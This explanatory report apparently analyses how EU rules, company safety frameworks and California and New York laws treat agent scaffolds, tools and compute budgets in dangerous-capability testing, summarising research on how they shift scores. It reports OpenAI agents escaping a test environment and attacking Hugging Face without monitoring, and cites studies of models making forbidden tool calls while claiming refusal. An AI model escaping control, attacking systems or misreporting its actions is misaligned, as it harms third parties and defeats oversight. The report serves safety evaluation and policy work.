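*Garcia* will not resolve how far this goes, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They had 90 days, ending in April, to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. There had been no trial on whether Google had in fact supplied a component. The court's earlier order also treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age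 checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

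The complaint bases this on allegations that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could take destructive actions to complete a task, and deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. As in *Garcia*, foreseeability applies to a type of danger, so these allegations don't depend on OpenAI having foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

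The state is suing under California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the authorities act against conduct that endangers the community, rather than claiming compensation for a defective product. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The suit is closer to Article 55 than *Garcia* was, since a public authority is trying to prevent wide harm in future. But the suit began with an incident, and Article 55 requires an assessment even if there hasn't been one.

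OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that California's suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because it is hard to argue that a problem was unforeseeable if every major lab had identified it. The reply may be more helpful for arguing that OpenAI acted reasonably.

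The case is less than three weeks old, and no ruling has been reported on whether the attack was foreseeable. Even if California wins, the judgment may offer little guidance on products that other companies build. OpenAI ran the tests itself and controlled the environment and safeguards, so the court will not have to decide what a model provider should foresee about a customer's agent.

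## What developers' safety frameworks and US state laws ask for

Model providers have had to choose their test setups without waiting for the courts. Many have published their approach in a safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will look for dangerous abilities in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, introduced the idea in 2023, and its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a framework.

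OpenAI and Anthropic each have two safety frameworks, one voluntary and one written with regulators in mind. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It still uses its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

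OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If a customer's agent could kill 200 people, only the second framework would clearly apply.

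### Scaffolds and tools in tests

OpenAI makes its most detailed promise about scaffolds in the Preparedness Framework. It intends its tests to approximate everything the attacker in a given threat scenario could get out of the model. Evaluators therefore use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators may also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

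This promise goes further than point (2)(b) of the Code's Appendix 3.2 in one respect, because it doesn't depend on which integrations OpenAI knows about. A team that used a weak scaffold while a much better one was freely available would break the promise even if nobody on the team had heard of the better one. But the promise is about attackers, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to reproduce the ordinary products its customers build, such as the battery-trading system in the earlier example.

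Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closer to the Code's expected use context. The company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model) so that its tests also cover systems that people will likely build with the model. This covers fewer systems than the Code, which requires a provider to match a known integration unless it can exclude a similar use. Google DeepMind also ties the exercise to threats it has already identified and decides for itself what is appropriate. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

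Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has no rule about using scaffolds or tools in tests. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous and to publish its findings in regular Risk Reports.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific. The first, in 2023, included a rule about using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and dangerous ones. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current text has neither. The Code's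 drafters also tried numerical targets and dropped them, but kept a general standard for elicitation.

None of this shows that Anthropic tests its models without tools. The policy is voluntary, Anthropic covers regulatory requirements in other documents, and as a signatory of the Code it has to follow Appendix 3.2. But the policy alone doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular test setup.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on what a model is connected to. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and covertly. An unchanged model could therefore cross this threshold because somebody connected it to more sensitive systems. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in governments and other high-stakes settings.

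OpenAI accounts for tools differently, by including them in the definitions of its highest danger levels. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do without human intervention. A model can reach the Critical level for biology if people could connect it to laboratory equipment and have it complete the whole process of making a biological threat. Testing a model without tools could hardly rule out either level.

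| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds and tools in tests | Best scaffolds now available, highest settings, almost no refusals | State-of-the-art evaluations, no rule on particular scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolding and computing power | No specific rule |
| Later improvements by others | Treats one test as a lower bound | Treats one test as a lower bound | Conservative tests and early alert thresholds | New Risk Report every three to six months |
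| Planned or possible uses | Whatever the attacker in the threat scenario could achieve | "Foreseeable and material" risks | Systems people will likely build, for the threats identified | Listed threats, including AI with access to sensitive assets |
| What prompts a new assessment | A new agent or changed deployment that existing reports don't cover | Among other things, use or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk | A new version with materially greater capabilities | A significantly more capable public model, or certain internal ones |

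### When the model stays the same

Tests run before release cannot include scaffolds written afterwards. OpenAI deals with this by treating any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and it undertakes to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests as needed. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It recognises that others may put much more effort into getting results out of a model than its own evaluators do. These precautions are sensible, but neither company commits to a particular allowance for future scaffolds, so two evaluators could agree that a score is a lower bound and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

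The frameworks differ more when only the model's surroundings change. The start-up with the batteries, for example, appears months after release and does not change the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold and whose risks no existing report addresses. Its examples include a much more capable agent, the release of a model's weights and a significant new feature. These are all OpenAI's own decisions, so the framework doesn't obviously cover the start-up's product. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report if, for example, "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. The start-up's system isn't one of OpenAI's, though "the model's use" might be broad enough to include it. Measure 7.6 of the Code also refers to changes in integrations,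 but doesn't limit them to the provider's own systems. OpenAI's narrower wording can't reduce the obligations it accepted by signing the Code, but it may indicate where its staff will look for increased risk.

Google DeepMind does another full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The start-up uses the same version as everyone else, so neither condition applies. Google DeepMind does use information from monitoring in its risk analysis, and might learn about the batteries that way.

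Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed. Anthropic could therefore consider the start-up's system in a report within six months, if it knows about the system. For public models, it adds an analysis between reports only if it releases a significantly more capable one. Anthropic's policy also makes the official who oversees it responsible for reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships, so a big customer's plans might get attention earlier.

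A provider's safety argument can also fail to apply to its customers' products. One argument OpenAI lists for why a misaligned model would do no harm is that the system's design and permissions would leave it unable to. That may be convincing for an agent OpenAI runs itself. But when a model is sold through an API, the customer sets the permissions, so OpenAI would have to show that the risk was acceptable even with broad permissions.

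OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider what competitors have released. Under the Code's Appendix 3.2, the agents people use with a rival's model are a reason to test more. In Google DeepMind's framework, the availability of a similarly capable model with few safeguards is a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI attaches more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor, it must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released such a model, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This reasoning is partly right, since an attacker can choose the model with weaker safeguards. But a popular agent may have been built around one company's model, and then the existence of a rival model is weak evidence about the risk.

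### How a framework can meet the Code and stay vague

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the Code and partly on California's law, and included a key showing which passages come from each.

The template covers affordances more thoroughly than the companies' own frameworks do. Under it, a developer runs light tests during development each time effective compute doubles, and before giving the model new tools, opening access to new teams or using the model for significant internal operations. The developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model's configurations or affordances change materially.

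The difference matters for the six-monthly review of a developer's most capable models. METR's version lets a developer skip the review for lack of change only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all the same as before. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary as long as the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under OpenAI's wording, a thousand new connections to power equipment wouldn't by themselves require the six-monthly update, although they could still trigger an update for increased risk.

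Even METR's wording leaves much unresolved. Its trigger for new tools applies during development, when the developer connects them. After release, customers connect the tools, and the developer can reassess a change in affordances only if it learns of the change.

The Code doesn't require a framework to be much more precise. As METR notes, Measure 1.1 calls for a "high-level description" of the processes a signatory uses to assess and reduce risk. A developer could write that it uses state-of-the-art elicitation, considers the model's affordances and reassesses after material changes. That would probably be adequate, but readers couldn't tell whether "affordances" included other companies' products, who was responsible for finding those products, or how many of them the developer tested. Appendix 3.2 still applies when the evaluators run the tests. The details then go into the Model Report,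 which the AI Office reads but the public mostly doesn't.

A developer that copied METR's template might not comply with the Code, which requires a state-of-the-art framework, because METR states that it does not consider the template state of the art. A developer could improve on a vague promise with a short, specific one. In METR's separate template for companies behind the frontier, for example, developers that use agent benchmarks promise to experiment with several agent scaffolds, which an auditor could at least check.

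OpenAI is vaguest about harmful manipulation, the risk that depends most on how people use a model. It has set no tiers for this risk and describes its approach as exploratory. It believes that monitoring and other system-level measures may work better than evaluating the model before release. Microsoft made a similar argument during the drafting of the Code and lost, so Measure 4.1 requires tiers for this risk too. OpenAI's difficulty is understandable, because a model needs accounts, an audience and time to conduct an influence campaign, but tests could simulate all three.

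### From promises to published results

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, safety tests and risks. To judge a test, a reader needs to know the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and which safeguards the evaluators removed.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework expressly commits the company to describe the setup of each test. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic promises to include evaluations, their results and its safeguards in its Risk Reports, and to say when it has redacted something. A system card may contain much more than these frameworks require.

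The meaning of a result can depend on how many attempts the model had. Suppose a company reports that its model broke into 65 percent of practice networks. If the model had one attempt at each network, it is a capable attacker. If the evaluators gave it ten attempts and counted any success, its chance on a single attempt might be only 10 percent, because the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The higher figure is the right one for an attacker who can retry easily and without detection, while the lower figure is more relevant when the target blocks an intruder after the first failure.

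According to OpenAI, its biological tests measure how useful the model's information would be at five stages of creating a biological threat, including how well it helps with laboratory problems. They also measure how well the model works directly with tools, for example to order materials over the internet. But OpenAI describes the tests only in general terms, without giving the number of attempts, the computing budget or the scaffold. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model was weak or that the test was short.

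According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. "With the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This describes what the model can do in some integrations, so a software firm that wants to build on Astra would need to know which tools and access are required. If a command line is enough, the warning applies to thousands of products, because coding agents normally have one. If the model needs specialised software or access to private source code, the warning applies to far fewer.

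The July incident at Hugging Face suggests that OpenAI does remove safeguards for its tests, as it promised. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models involved were running in internal cybersecurity evaluations "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". California's complaint faults OpenAI for missing safeguards, but testing a model that doesn't refuse is different from failing to monitor the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI misjudged the model even though it had built the test environment and chosen the tools, and it will usually know much less about a customer's setup.

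OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Constantin also reported that OpenAI had begun to monitor the training runs of its most capable models. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also updated their frameworks in 2026, so it is worth checking the version before citing one of these documents.

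### State law and foreseeable risk

US state laws have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The law's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Anthropic, which supported the bill, called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

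The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Deployment includes making a model available for others to combine with their own software, so harm that comes through a customer's agent can count. The definition excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

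"Foreseeable" describes the risk here, much as it describes effects in the EU's definition of systemic risk, and the developer doesn't need to have known about the particular agent. But finding such a risk obliges the developer to do less than it would in the EU. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish its approach and follow it. The law has no counterpart to Appendix 3.2, so a developer whose framework promises no tests with other companies' tools can omit them without breaking the law. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but not when an unchanged model is integrated into a new system. Anthropic has argued that the law should require more detail about tests, which would at least make such omissions visible.

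An earlier and much broader California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and the models' "derivatives" from causing critical harm. Derivatives included many fine-tuned copies and any copy combined with other software. Under that definition, the refund agent contains a derivative, as does nearly every other product built on a large enough model. Developers would have had to take reasonable care over these derivatives, which they could never list in full, but would not have had to test each one.

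Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models because of their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. This objection is nearly the opposite of Microsoft's complaint about the Code. SB 53 kept the focus on large models and dropped the duty of care for derivatives.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a developer would have been responsible for harm caused by another person only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. That test would have excluded many unusual integrations, because a use can be foreseeable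 without being probable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53.

Congress could override both laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In a policy proposal, Anthropic argues that Congress should leave state law in place unless it enacts federal rules at least as rigorous as the strongest measures the company proposes. Even then, Anthropic wants the override to cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress would override some state laws, and that Anthropic had called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the narrow override in the policy proposal, a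 federal testing law could replace parts of SB 53 but would generally preserve other state-law claims, probably including a public nuisance suit like California's against OpenAI.

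## How much scaffolds, tools and computing budget change test results

Developers promise "appropriate" or "best available" scaffolds because the setup of a test can change its result. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this effect by running the same model on the same tasks with different software, tools or computing budgets. Some changes made no measurable difference, while others moved a score by almost 30 percentage points.

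### How an agent test runs

In a chat test, an evaluator sends the model a question and marks the reply. OpenAI says that many evaluators used to test models this way, but that a current model's performance also depends on its "harness", meaning the scaffold and the setup around it.

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model can break into a computer. The task is a short instruction to find secret text, known as a flag, on a practice server. The environment is that server and an isolated computer for the model to work from. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model submits a flag or reaches a limit.

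Scaffolds differ mainly in what happens inside the loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two scaffolds that METR uses for most of its tests. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the best-rated one.

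The limit is often a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model rereads the conversation at every step, so a long task can use millions of tokens even if the model writes little. Results vary from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task. A program checks the flag, and the score is the share of runs or tasks in which the model succeeded.

Mistakes at any of these stages can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The researchers also had to discard one scaffold because its worked examples included tasks from the test. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers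 because of a stray space or line break. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points depending only on which programming interface the evaluator used to reach the model. An evaluator therefore has to read the logs before concluding from a low score that a model cannot do the tasks.

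### The elicitation shortfall

Even a test without such mistakes can miss part of what a model can do. The elicitation shortfall measures how much:

shortfall = best success rate in any plausible setup − best success rate in any tested setup

For a signatory, the plausible setups include at least those that its tests must match under Appendix 3.2 of the Code. The figures in the following example are all invented.

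| Setup | Success rate | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window without tools | 4% | Yes |
| Simple loop with a command line | 31% | Yes |
| Same loop with ten times the token budget | 44% | No |
| Specialised scaffold with the larger budget | 52% | No |

The shortfall here is 52 − 31 = 21 points. If the evaluators had also tried the larger budget with the simple loop, the shortfall would have been 8 points. If they had tried five more weak scaffolds instead, it would still be 21, because only the best tested setup counts. If the provider's Framework put the boundary of a dangerous tier at 50 percent, even a shortfall of 8 points would leave the model in the wrong tier.

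Nobody knows the true shortfall between a real model's test score and what it could achieve, since someone may always build a better scaffold. An experiment can only compare the setups it includes. The gap between its best and worst scaffolds is the shortfall for an evaluator who tested only the worst one. Part of that gap may be due to chance. A measured success rate of 50 percent on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the highest of several scores tends to be a little too high.

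### The same model in different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model was to attempt each question three times in each of three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that wrote a full plan before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 28 points higher once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points.

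The experiment did not completely isolate the scaffold's effect. The ReAct loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off to control costs. With reasoning on, the models might have done some of the planning themselves that the more elaborate scaffolds added.

Differences on coding tasks are similar in size. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds for the same model on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, entered with nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems. Repeat entries of the same scaffold and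 model differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates explain only part of the gap. But teams choose what to submit, so a leaderboard is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

No single scaffold was best for every model. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software. But on web navigation, Claude models did better with one specialised scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. *How good is your harness?* also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model in command-line tasks, where choosing the best scaffold helped about as much as choosing the best model. In a much smaller test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one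 scaffold setting altered GPT-4o's score by up to 4 out of 15 customer-service tasks.

These interactions matter when a provider compares two models to show that the new one is "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a new scaffold changes scores but roughly preserves the ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that this depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means all scaffolds rank the models alike, agreement was 0.85 for reproducing research papers but only 0.15 for web navigation, although the second estimate is very uncertain. A provider that compares the models in only one scaffold may therefore get their order wrong on some kinds of task.

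### When a plain scaffold does as well

METR tested whether popular commercial coding agents would give models a longer time horizon than its own scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in its ReAct scaffold and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in its Triframe scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

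To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR repeated that test with 32 million per task instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed. METR also pointed out that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas no one is there to answer questions during its tests. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

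METR's null result comes from comparing one competent agent setup with another. The plain scaffold could already run commands, read the output and correct mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have done without those abilities.

Plain and elaborate scaffolds can also reach similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds with each of two models and found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight budget, the scaffold that uses more tokens would run out first, and an evaluator might mistake that for a lack of skill.

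A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 research-reproduction tasks (82.1 percent) in each of two scaffolds. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so the model solved six in each scaffold that it missed in the other, and 38 across both. Some of this difference is probably luck, since a second run in the same scaffold would also change some outcomes. But an attacker can try both scaffolds, so using both is a plausible setup.

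### Larger computing budgets

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have studied the computing budget most closely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. They used the same ReAct-style scaffold throughout, ran each task ten times and let the model submit multiple answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

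| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
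| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger computing budgets raised scores on the two software benchmarks only a little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose, even though its usual budget was tiny. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of that benchmark's problems.

The study counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later submitted a different one. This would overstate the performance of a medical assistant, whose user may not know which answer to trust. It is more realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

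Budgets matter most for long cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported gains of up to 59 percent on simulated attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

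A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, at METR's 50 percent success rate. By AISI's estimate, a 27-hour task needs about 10 to 27 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A budget that was ample for 2025 models may therefore be too small for current ones.

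Other studies have found that extra computing power often doesn't help. When Kapoor and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of four models, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. But they changed how long a model thought before each step, not how long the agent could work, and the high setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) did test longer runs, with ten models, and found that performance reached a plateau. Making several separate attempts also helped only to a limited extent, because the models struggled to recognise which attempt was right. That study left out methods that compress the conversation, which McFadyen and colleagues used, so some of the plateau may come from how the scaffold handles long conversations.

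### The 2023 estimate in training compute

According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that some improvements made after training were worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. One agent scaffold was worth about a tenfold increase. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations and using the scaffold would perform on the benchmark like a model trained with 10^25 operations without it. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25.

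A scaffold can still add a lot to a finished model, but the multiples are out of date. They describe models trained mainly to produce text, and scaffolds have become much more complex since. Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that a specialised scaffold could sometimes match a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But the saving is in running a model, so it can't confirm an estimate about training. The researchers also lacked the data to tell whether scaffolds had improved over time. A provider that used "ten times" as its safety margin would be relying on a figure nobody has shown to be right for current models.

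### Refusals in chat and in agents

The setup can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools such as a patient-record search or a wire transfer. A program checked the models' tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate: it refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made an unsafe call on about 150 of the requests it had refused.

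The models in that study were fairly small, but larger ones have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes attempted a forbidden action and then declined the request in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised.

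The share of runs without a forbidden call still varied with the wording of those instructions, by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. The software firm writes the refund agent's instructions, so the model provider can't assume that results from its own test wording will carry over.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two small models refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools, and fewer still when they had to use them. Telling the models in a chat window that they were agents barely changed how often they refused (from 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests for one, and from 94 to 96 percent for the other), so a provider cannot reproduce this drop that way.

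An unsafe tool call doesn't always cause harm, because the system may block it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that software that enforced rules on tool calls reduced leaks of private information in all six models they tested, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. A customer with good permission controls might therefore prevent harm that the model's training would not, but a provider can't count on every customer having them.

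Scaffolds have less effect on some other safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold lowered scores by less than a point. A third scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered scores by 7.3 points, largely because it lost the multiple-choice options. The effects varied widely between models. On the flattery questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The near-zero averages are poor evidence about dangerous actions, since the benchmarks tested answers to questions.

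### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Scaffolds may matter less now that developers train models to use tools and plan their own work, and there is some evidence for this. Epoch AI says scaffolds affect weaker models most, and METR's null result concerned two strong models. On Starace's easier questions, the gap between scaffolds was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, and between 4 and 13 points for the three most capable models.

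This pattern did not hold on the harder questions. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to scaffolds. A weak model may fail a hard task in any scaffold, whereas a stronger one is close enough to success for better planning to help.

Training can also make a model work better in a particular scaffold. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5 percent better in Anthropic's own agent kit than in a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios. Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally good results for Claude models in Claude Code on one benchmark, and speculate that a developer could train a model and its scaffold to suit each other. METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks, so the effect is not universal. Where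 it exists, a provider that tests only in a general scaffold will underestimate its model, even if the scaffold is good.

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the preceding year, estimated progress on cyber tasks was about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A provider that kept its old token budget would therefore underestimate capabilities by more with each new model.

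### What this means for Appendix 3.2

These results support the Code's use of "equivalent" for the scaffolds that tests must match. To measure what a model can do, a provider can often replace a customer's agent with a plain loop, as long as it has the same kinds of tools and a large budget. Between working scaffolds, the error will often be less than 15 points, but it can approach 30 on hard tasks or with a poorly matched scaffold. That is too much if the score is near a tier boundary.

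Leaving out the tools is much worse, because a model with no command line or network access can't attack a practice server by itself and could lose the entire score it would have earned with them. To test refusals, the provider needs to match the deployed system more closely, including tools that the model believes it can use and several versions of the standing instructions. Chat results alone could miss half or more of the unsafe actions, depending on how the model behaves with tools. None of these experiments measured help with biological weapons, so a provider can't use their figures to decide how much to allow for that risk.

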